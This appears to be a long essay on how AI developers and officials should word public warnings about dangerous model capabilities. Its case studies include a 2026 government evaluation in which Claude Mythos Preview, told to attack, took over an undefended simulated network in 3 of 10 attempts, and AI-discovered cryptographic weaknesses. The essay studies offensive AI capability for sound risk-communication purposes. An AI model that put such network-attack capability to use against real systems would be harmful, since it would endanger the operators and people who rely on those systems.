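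Stating a claim's limits does not guarantee that coverage will include them, but where a limit appears may affect whether it survives. "Weakly defended" was part of the sentence that stated the finding, so anyone who quoted the finding had to quote the limit too. The phrase appeared in The Decoder's headline and The Record's article. Marcus also used it in *Claude Mythos, evaluated*, where he hoped that no critical infrastructure was still weakly defended. He concluded that the model was much less frightening than Friedman had claimed, but that it would still help attackers more than its predecessors did. "Cannot say for sure" was in a separate sentence, and one outlet turned it into "can't". These are only a handful of articles, but putting the limit in the same sentence as the finding takes no extra effort.

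### The parts of a sound claim

Most of these misreadings began when someone left out one part of the claim. The table lists nine parts that a developer or evaluator should include, with the April evaluation as the example.

| Part | In the April evaluation | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and sub-skill | Cyberattacks, with separate results for single challenges and long attacks | "It can hack anything" |
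| Conditions | Testers told the model to attack, let it into the network and limited its computing budget | "It attacks unprompted" |
| Comparator | 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6 | Calling a record weak, or a small gain a leap |
| Denominator | 3 of 10 attempts | Reading "can" as "always does" |
| Cost | A budget in tokens, with no price | Assuming that an attack is cheap, or too expensive to matter |
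| Uncertainty | No range given | Treating 30% as a precise rate |
| What failed | Cooling Tower, in the ordinary network | Thinking that industrial equipment is safe |
| What was not tested | Well-defended systems | Thinking that good defences are enough |
| Action | Updates, access controls, secure configuration, logs | Alarm that nobody can act on |

The institute's post covers only cybersecurity, so a developer who imitates it should add a sentence about other domains to the "not tested" part, with a link to the full capability profile.

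The nine parts will not all fit in a headline, or even in a first paragraph. If space is short, the writer should keep the sub-skill, the denominator and the most important condition in one sentence, because changing any of them changes what the reader thinks the model did.

### What three successes in ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A model with a true rate of about 7% would succeed three or more times in ten about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of about 65% would succeed three or fewer times about 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call the range between these two rates a 95% confidence interval, and usually treat the rates within it as compatible with the result. A careful writer would therefore report "3 of 10 attempts, compatible with a true rate of roughly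 7% to 65%".

A run of failures also leaves room for doubt. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁰.

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. So a model that failed all ten attempts could still succeed about one time in four, and the failures don't show that it can't do the task.

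The figure applies to Opus 4.6, which had ten attempts at The Last Ones with the same budget and never finished. Its true rate could be anywhere up to about 26%, which overlaps with the range for Mythos Preview. Suppose that the two models were equally good and shared three successes between their twenty attempts. The chance that all three would fall to Mythos Preview is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 10.5%.

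That is too high to rule out luck. The average number of steps is better evidence of a difference because it includes every attempt, even the failures. The software developer Rob Bowley read the institute's longer paper on its methods and reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Opus 4.6 reached 22 steps in its best attempt. Mythos Preview reached 22 on average.

An attacker may also need only one success. At a true rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

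1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%,

and even at 7% it is about 52%. Quinn's word "struggles" is therefore a poor guide to the danger. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, and later attempts would become harder.

The interval covers only chance variation within this one test. The difference between a simulated network and a hospital's is probably a larger source of uncertainty, and nobody can calculate it from ten attempts. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells security testing, so Slater has a reason to find existing tests inadequate, but the institute had made much the same point about its own simulations.

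The result also depends on the token budget. The AI Security Institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The institute has since explained that larger budgets used to make little difference because older models soon got stuck, but that with newer models, a cap on tokens or time can hide much of what they can do. The cap can also change the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 67 to 91 days when the institute allowed 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days when it allowed 50 million. A figure such as the ministers' "every four months" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

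### What an attack costs

Bowley argued that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply. According to Bowley, the best Opus 4.6 attempt cost about $80, and Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token. Allowing for extra tokens on the harder steps, Bowley estimated that each Mythos Preview attempt would cost $880, and each success roughly $2,900 to $3,500. An expert would charge about $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work, the time estimated in the institute's paper.

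The estimate of $880 is probably too high. The institute limited both models to 100 million tokens, so an attempt that used the whole budget should cost about 5 × $80 = $400, unless Mythos Preview used a more expensive mix of tokens. The cost of a success is

cost per attempt ÷ success rate,

which comes to about $1,300 at a 30% success rate. But the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the cost could be anywhere from about $5,700 to $600. The institute's post also gives 20 hours for the human expert instead of 14, which would raise the expert's bill to between $2,500 and $3,800. These figures can't settle which is cheaper. They also leave out a criminal who has no expert to hire, for whom the comparison hardly matters.

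In a separate test of its own computing systems, the AI Security Institute reported costs more usefully. One model used under £150 in tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Giving both figures keeps readers from mistaking the cost of the one successful search for the cost of the whole project. Neither figure includes staff time, and the institute found that sorting important reports from noise required its most experienced engineers. A claim about cost should mention that work too.

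### Words and numbers for probability

Companies often describe the chance of a danger in words rather than numbers. Anthropic calls some dangers "very unlikely", and OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. Readers interpret these words differently. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%.

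Experts also differ on what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and that one meant 8 slopes in 100. Some of them may see even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high. A security specialist might call a 10% chance of a successful attack on a power station "likely", and an ordinary reader would take the word to mean "more likely than not".

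Companies use some of the vaguest phrases when their tests are inconclusive. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews research in which people translated "not certain" into anything from 5% to 70%, and lists "it cannot be ruled out" among the phrases too vague to be useful. OpenAI's August statement was honest, but a reader could not tell whether the company thought a crossing was remote or probable.

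The largest body of evidence comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its terms numerically, so "very likely" means a chance above 90% and "unlikely" means one below 33%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports in 17 languages and asked what probability the writers had in mind. In every sample, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers of an AI company's report may likewise think a "very unlikely" disaster is more probable than the company means, and a "very likely" one less probable.

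Putting the numbers next to the words helps readers interpret them as intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports, asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writers could have meant, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, an answer of 1% to 15% and an official range of 5% to 20% share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of about 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw the range in brackets after each phrase.

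Where the numbers appeared mattered. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, helped little. In the earlier IPCC research, people opened the linked table only about one time in eight. A company that defines "very unlikely" in an appendix should therefore expect few readers to use the definition.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) also recommends changing the definitions to match how people already use the words. When researchers tried this, consistency with the definitions rose from 26% to about 40%, which is still low.

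Numbers can also mislead, because people tend to take them as a sign of measurement and expertise. Nobody has calculated the probability that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network, so "a 20% chance" would present a guess as a result. Teigen describes a principle that a statement's precision should match the quality of the knowledge behind it. For the April evaluation, this favours "3 of 10 attempts" over "30%", because the count shows how small the test was. If a company has only its experts' judgement, it can give a range and call it a judgement. If it has no basis even for a range, it should write "we have not tested this".

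### Whether admitting limits costs trust

Companies may lose little trust by admitting what they don't know. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. They added statements of uncertainty to facts about subjects such as migration and global warming. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. A numerical range had little effect on trust.

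Those facts came from official sources, and the result might not hold for a company warning about its own product. The response to the April evaluation is a little closer to that situation. Martin praised its "rigorous realism", partly because it admitted that the tests lacked defenders, but Quinn used the same admission to question whether the danger was as great as Anthropic had implied. Admitting a limit will sometimes give sceptics evidence. It is still worth doing, because what the institute knew in April justified Quinn's doubt about well-defended systems.

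### Rewriting two sentences

Computing's article opens with a model "capable of carrying out multi-step attacks with minimal human input". Nothing in the phrase is false, but a reader would not guess how easy the target was. A better version would be:

"In tests published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and testers had told the model to attack it and given it access."

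The new version replaces "capable of" with a count, so the reader learns that the model usually failed. "Multi-step attacks" could mean any attack on any target, so the rewrite specifies the one the institute tested. It also replaces "minimal human input" with what people did, which was to tell the model to attack and give it access. The date lets anyone reading in December see that the result is old. The words "that nobody was defending" are in the middle of the sentence that states the finding, so an editor can't easily cut them and keep the finding.

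The falsely reassuring example comes from Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. It reports that the model "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although the article quotes the institute's "cannot say for sure" correctly further down. The sentence could become:

"Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute expects it to do better with a larger computing budget. The institute has not tested the model against well-defended networks and does not know whether it could break into them."

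"Can't" implies that the model tried and failed, so the rewrite states instead that no test was done. "Reliably" is easier to justify, because a model that usually fails against an undefended network would probably fail more often against a well-defended one. But an attacker who can try many times does not need a reliable tool, and a hospital manager might conclude from the original sentence that the hospital's defences are good enough. So the rewrite includes what the model did achieve and the reason to expect it to achieve more. In a notice to hospitals, the institute's advice about updates and access controls should come next.

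### Whether to write "this is not superintelligence"

A developer who remembers Friedman's column may want to add a denial that the model is a general superintelligence. Some readers probably already assume it is, and the denial would correct their mistake. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes an analysis of British coverage that found it tended to create the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" that could solve nearly any problem.

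Repeating a false idea to correct it seems fairly safe, even when the audience is new to it, despite the usual objection that a denial spreads the idea it denies. In 2020 Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this objection in three experiments with 1,718 people, using false claims that the participants had probably never heard. A week later, people who had read a correction believed the claims no more than people who had seen neither claim nor correction.

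An older experiment, however, suggests that a denial can backfire. In 1981 Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper-style headlines about individuals, some of which denied that the person had done something wrong. Readers thought somewhat worse of a person after a denial than after a neutral headline, perhaps because they wondered why anyone had needed to deny it. This experiment measured impressions of people, whereas Ecker and colleagues measured belief in factual claims. Still, a bare denial in a headline gives no reason to accept it, so a developer that denies something should explain why in the same place. None of these researchers tested denials about AI.

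Even if the denial does not backfire, it tells the reader little, because it is true of weak and strong models alike. It could also reassure people too much. Teigen explains that some expressions draw attention to what will not happen and others to what might. "Not superintelligence" is probably the first kind, and a reader could infer from it that the model is unremarkable outside cybersecurity. That would be wrong about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced as its most capable frontier model to date.

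The developer should therefore leave the denial out of the headline and the opening paragraph, and describe the scope directly:

"This test measured only the model's ability to attack computer networks. The model's other abilities are also stronger than those of our earlier models. The full report gives our results for those abilities and lists the domains we have not tested."

The omission loses little, because commentators on the April evaluation argued mostly about how dangerous the model was in cybersecurity. If a journalist asks whether the model is superintelligent, the spokesperson should say no and name some ordinary work it still does badly, but add that it is the strongest model the company has built.

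## Choose who speaks, to whom, and what to ask of them

People judge a warning partly by who gives it, and AI companies start at a disadvantage. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026) in late 2025, and 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI. No other institution in the survey scored lower. The federal government scored 20% and independent experts 43%.

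The question was about making decisions, so it doesn't show how many people would believe a company that called its own model dangerous. But the gap is large enough to suggest that outside experts should confirm the danger and its limits. Fewer than half of respondents trusted independent experts, so even their confirmation would not persuade everyone.

### Speakers who gain from a warning

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people an argument for either stronger or weaker courts, attributed to a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was very persuasive when arguing for stronger courts but persuaded few people when arguing for weaker ones. People seem to give extra weight to an argument that goes against the speaker's own interest.

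An AI company's warning can go against its interest by leading to regulation or lost sales, but it can also advertise the model. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November amid rumours that AI had broken encryption. One day's share price can have many causes, but investors apparently did not treat the rumour as bad news for the company, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether the company did.

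Outside experts may have conflicts of interest too. Some sell security services, and others depend on the company for access to its models. An announcement should state who chose the experts, whether the company paid them and what they could test.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

That same Monday evening, Anthropic published a finding that was easy to exaggerate. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards the US government has chosen to protect data from future quantum computers, which could break older methods such as RSA. Both standards use lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on hard problems about grids of points. Anthropic described the attack in one of four papers, and the results in the other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

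The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its own judgement the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) stated that, against the actual standards, the attack needs "vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks", which were already impractical. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. CIRG added that Anthropic had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system.

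An attack can be faster in theory and slower in practice, because the theory describes what happens as the problem grows. Suppose that an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new one takes

n^(8 × log₂ n).

At n = 256, the new attack is far slower than the old one, taking 2⁵¹² steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. At n = 4,096, it is far faster, taking 2¹¹⁵² steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. These figures come from invented formulas, but the number of steps in Anthropic's attack grows in the same general way. The two standards keep n fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so they stay in the range where the new attack is slower. CIRG estimated that breaking even their weakest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

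CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would threaten real systems. It advised organisations to continue switching to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine methods based on different mathematics.

Each speaker covered what it was best placed to judge. Anthropic supplied the papers, with computer-checked proofs, and acknowledged that the result lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. CIRG judged how far the attack reached. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

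Anthropic had taken a similar approach in July, when Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and in a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states in its opening summary that the findings "do not currently affect any production systems". According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the company asked outside academics to validate the results and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's developers.

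### Whether the coverage kept the limits

Specialist coverage of the lattice papers mostly reported their limits. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry*, explained that the attack was faster only in theory. New Zealand's Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, published Ilanko's *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity* (2026) the next day.

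CBS News' *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* kept the word "theoretical", but its readers could have thought that websites were already at risk. The phrase "internet encryption" is partly accurate, because some internet traffic already uses the new standards, but the headline omits that the attack needs a quantum computer.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) confused matters with a separate warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It did not name the affected methods. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the agency meant Anthropic's papers.

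It did not. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that these had nothing to do with the lattice papers. By then, officials had spent most of a week issuing messages about two different findings:

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Message | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
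| 30 November | Anthropic and CIRG | The attack is theoretical, so keep switching to the new standards | Lattice papers |
| 2 December | NSA | "Significant threat"; speed up the switch immediately | Undisclosed weaknesses |
| 2 December | NSA with two other US agencies | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Undisclosed weaknesses |
| 2 December | NCSC, reported by Woollacott | Keep to existing timetables | Lattice papers |
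| 2 December | NCSC | Take urgent action, in line with its timetables | Undisclosed weaknesses |
| 3 December | NIST | Still confident in the new standards | Lattice papers |
| 3 December | NCSC | The discovery is new, valid and separate from the lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | No immediate threat to the public | Undisclosed weaknesses |

Most of these messages are compatible, because a weakness can be a significant threat to secret military data without being an immediate threat to everyone else. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's two statements. On 2 December, an organisation in Britain could have read both that the NCSC wanted it to keep to its timetable and that it should act urgently. The News International's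 *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) covered both findings in a single story.

Even experts drew different conclusions from what the NSA left out. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of encryption, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautioned that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each type, so a method missing from its list is not necessarily insecure. Neither could check which conclusion was right. Bitcoin also relies on elliptic curves, and its price fell by more than a quarter between Tuesday and Saturday.

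The three agencies also added confusion by calling the developers "American SI companies", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. They used the abbreviation as a name for the industry and did not claim that any model was superintelligent. But anyone who looked it up would learn that superintelligence companies had found weaknesses in the world's encryption, and could conclude that the models were superintelligent in general, which a one-domain warning should avoid implying. "AI companies" would have been just as accurate.

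### GPT-2 in 2019

Outsiders could check the lattice claim on the day they heard it, but they could not do the same with OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, which people still cite as a false alarm. When OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019, it published a paper and a small version but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam.

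OpenAI itself described the danger, without an outside panel. A few journalists had tried the full model, but most researchers could not. *The Guardian*'s headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators", and many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University tested how credible people found the models' writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version about a quarter of its size scored 6.07. In August, two computer science graduates announced that they had built their own copy using about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

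The staged release helped by giving researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it weakened the warning because most outsiders couldn't test the claim until nine months after they heard it. By then, the absence of visible harm made the warning look foolish, although a lack of harm after a cautious release doesn't show that the caution was unnecessary.

Anthropic could publish its lattice papers because an impractical attack doesn't help criminals. A company with a working exploit can't publish it, but it can show the evidence privately to experts and let them publish their own conclusions, including any the company dislikes. CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. This would help outsiders judge how widely a danger extends.

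### Telling a few people first

A private warning gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic shared its lattice drafts with cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and CIRG's assessment was ready on publication day. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing partners had a similar purpose.

Rumours also spread during those two weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who had seen the findings. The lattice papers were not about RSA, but Elon Musk posted that he had heard an AI lab could break RSA-2048, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*. Semblen's *NSA urges faster post-quantum encryption upgrade* reports that Germany's cybersecurity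 agency started examining the claim.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces many of the early rumours to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that the labs were almost certainly withholding "bombshells". Aaronson was partly right, since Anthropic and OpenAI did have undisclosed findings. Some of the rumours were wrong in detail but right that the companies were hiding something, which made denials harder to believe.

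The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of leaking in any week, independently of the others. Over two weeks, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

for ten people, and

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

for fifty. So a company should expect a large private briefing to become public and should have a short statement ready.

For the lattice papers, that statement could have been: "We will publish research on lattice cryptography on 30 November. It does not affect RSA or make any system in use practical to attack." This would have corrected the RSA rumour without revealing the method. The same approach would be risky for the undisclosed weaknesses, because if the companies denied every false rumour, people could identify the affected method from the one they did not deny. The companies could still have announced on 2 December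 that the findings were separate from the lattice papers. The NCSC said so the next day, and the companies did on the 5th.

Knodel argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is good advice before rumours start, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation. Soghoian proposes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the government brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST as the government's public voice. NIST is probably a better choice than the NSA, which also breaks codes and so has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret.

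### What each audience needs

People need different information depending on what they can do about the danger. For a model that writes exploits, a developer might plan its warnings as follows:

| Audience | When to tell them | What they need to know | What to ask of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | First, in private | The flaw, how to reproduce it and a suggested repair | Repair it by an agreed date |
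| Regulators | Before release | All the results, including inconclusive and missing tests | Check the evidence and agree on one public account |
| Operators of critical systems | When a repair or workaround exists, or sooner if attacks have begun | Which systems the flaw affects and how urgent the work is | Apply the repair, restrict access and report attacks |
| Press | Shortly before publication, under an embargo | The claim with its limits, and outside experts to call | Name the domain and keep the test conditions |
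| Public | At publication, or once rumours spread | Whether the danger affects them | One simple step, or nothing |

Maintainers are the first people to tell because nobody else can repair the software. Including a suggested repair matters because AI models can find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, and a long list of problems without fixes may only add to the backlog.

Regulators need to hear early partly so that they don't contradict one another. The NSA addressed its advice to operators of classified and military systems, telling them to list their encryption methods and remove several that it had not approved. Other operators had to guess whether the urgency applied to them. The NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. An operator could conclude from the earlier date that the companies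 know something worse. The companies may simply find it easier to move quickly, but they should explain why their date is earlier.

Journalists need independent experts who are ready to talk. On 3 December Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people "Do not ignore this". According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes a mathematician who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". When a warning is news in itself, the speakers should agree on its scope before any of them posts about it.

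For a model that is dangerous in biology, health agencies and companies that make custom DNA would take the maintainers' place in the order, because a software update can't protect people from a disease. The public explanation should leave out details that could help someone make a weapon.

### Fear without something to do

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of how people respond to frightening messages. According to Witte, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can act try to reduce the danger, while others try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. If the model is right, a vague warning about AI could lead some people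 to dismiss it as hype.

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, covering 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations more than other messages or no message. This modest effect means that the average person who saw a frightening message responded more strongly than about 61% of the comparison group.

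Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they told people they could do something effective (d = 0.43, compared with 0.21 when they did not). But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which frightening messages backfired, so their results support only a weaker version of Witte's model. Fear without an action seems to be less useful on average, but not harmful.

A 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues was less encouraging. It included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's ability to respond. A greater threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something about it (d = 0.31). This design is better suited to testing Witte's model, but the analysis rests on few studies. Most of the research also concerns health risks such as smoking, where people can reduce the danger themselves, whereas few people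 can do much about a foreign intelligence service with an AI model.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI and cyberattacks. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the warning in *Act now*, with a headline that models specialised for cyberattacks were "only months away" and a summary line calling for a "whole-of-organisation and whole-of-society response".

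Judged by this research, the warning is a weak message for the public. It presents the threat as serious and urgent but calls for a whole-of-society response, which nobody can carry out alone. It is somewhat better for company directors, because it makes clear that they should not leave the problem to the IT department. Even they would need a list of steps, such as the AI Security Institute's advice on updates and access controls. Based on Tannenbaum's evidence, the warning probably helped a little and did little harm.

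The word "specialised" is also misleading, because Mythos Preview, which had been attacking software since April, was a general-purpose model. Readers of the headline might picture a purpose-built hacking tool and assume that ordinary AI models were safe.

The NCSC gave the public a better message in December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. He told people not to worry about their bank accounts, because anyone using reputable services and devices with automatic updates would receive the new protection without doing anything. By contrast, a US official quoted in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) said "People don't need to hoard food", which did not explain why they were safe.

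For the exploit-writing model, a public notice in the same style might read:

"Our new AI model can find security flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. We have reported the flaws we found, and software companies are fixing them. Keep automatic updates on to get the fixes."

Before publishing the second sentence, the developer should confirm that the maintainers have begun the repairs. Otherwise, the notice would reassure people about protection they do not yet have.

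## Test the wording on readers before publication

Writers can't tell from rereading their own public notice whether other people will understand it. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, point out that experts tend to treat themselves as typical readers, which works among colleagues but often fails with the public. For example, engineers use "100-year flood" for a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, but people think such a flood is more likely and more predictable when they read that phrase than when they read the percentage. A developer could be just as wrong about how people interpret "exploit" or "not tested".

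### The mental models approach

A mental model is a person's set of beliefs about how something works, including mistaken ones. In the 1990s Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a method of writing warnings by comparing experts' mental models with the public's. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012) says a message should focus on "the things that people need to know but do not already".

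Experts first draw an influence diagram, which uses arrows to link the factors that affect an outcome. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* gives the example of an arrow from age to severe COVID-19, because knowing someone's age should change the prediction. The diagram should cover what readers need for their own decisions, so the experts also have to ask readers about those decisions.

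Next, researchers interview people from the intended audience. They begin with open questions and raise particular topics only later, to avoid suggesting answers. When Bostrom and others asked people in the early 1990s to "tell us about climate change", people mentioned the ozone hole and aerosol cans but rarely energy use, a gap that a direct question about energy would have hidden.

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to find the most common beliefs. If one person in five holds a belief, the chance that 15 interviews all miss it is

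0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%.

The chance is about 46% for a belief that one person in 20 holds. Researchers then survey a larger group to find out how common each belief is.

Comparing the interviews with the diagram shows which gaps in understanding matter. Homeowners in one study thought that radon, a radioactive gas, contaminated a house for a long time, as toxic waste does. This mistake might have stopped them from trying to fix the problem, which was easy to do. Sometimes the experts have the gap, as in Kenya, where those who wanted farmers to disinfect poultry carcasses had not realised that shoppers feared the disinfectant.

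The writers then draft a message that fills the important gaps, using words from the interviews. In the simplest test, people read the draft and say whatever comes to mind. The writers revise it, experts check that it is still accurate, and a randomised trial compares it with another message.

### A warning about drinking water

Claassen, Hartmann and Wuijts (2021), in *How to Address Consumers' Concerns and Information Needs*, used the method on a web page about GenX, a group of industrial chemicals found in some Dutch drinking water. The page belonged to their employer, RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. They held two workshops with water companies, industry and authorities, and interviewed 28 members of the public. Some people thought safe water contained no contaminants, and many did not understand what a safety limit meant.

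The researchers rewrote the page to answer these points and tested the materials on 21 people. They then randomly assigned 510 adults to the old text, the new text, or the new text with an infographic about how experts assess risks. Concern about cancer-causing substances rose after all three versions, but less among people who read the new text. The infographic made no detectable difference, and some readers found it complicated.

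Concern about microbes also rose, although GenX is a chemical, and the new text did not reduce that rise. A warning about one danger may have increased worry about another, even after careful rewriting. The evidence is weak because, as in the mobile phone experiment described earlier, no group read an unrelated text. The infographic also covered microbes, though only one group saw it.

The new text had no detectable effect on whether people accepted the official limits or how they said they would use tap water. Claassen and colleagues chose to measure readers' concern after reading instead of their knowledge, so the results don't show whether readers were as concerned as they should have been. An AI developer that judged its wording only by how calm readers felt would tend to choose the most falsely reassuring version.

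### How well the approach works

Many researchers have used the method, but few have tested it rigorously. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of studies found by February 2014, identified more than 100 papers that had used it. Only 12 tested a finished message, and only five of those reported randomly assigning participants. All 12 found a benefit on at least one measure, usually knowledge. But researchers often wrote both the message and the questions, so they could easily have asked about facts that appeared only in their own message.

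One of the stronger trials avoided part of this problem. In *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk* (2004), Downs, Murray and colleagues randomly gave 300 girls an interactive video, a book with the same content, or ordinary brochures. According to the review, the video group did not learn significantly more than the others, but six months later they were less likely to report a diagnosis of a sexually transmitted disease. Laboratory tests for chlamydia showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. A trial that measured only knowledge would have missed the benefit.

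It is unclear whether better wording can stop people from over-generalising. *The Efficacy of Different Methods for Informing the Public* (Read and Morgan, 1998) found that most people thought any high-voltage power line they could see was exposing them to strong magnetic fields. The fields usually weaken with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts their strength to a quarter. People learned this easily with every teaching method tested. By contrast, limiting the mobile phone warning to phones did not stop readers from worrying about other sources of radiation.

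Read and Morgan suspect that their participants learned easily because they had no existing theory about distance to give up. If they are right, AI developers would have a harder task, since many people already seem to expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together. A sentence limiting the danger to cybersecurity would contradict that belief.

### Interview questions for an AI warning

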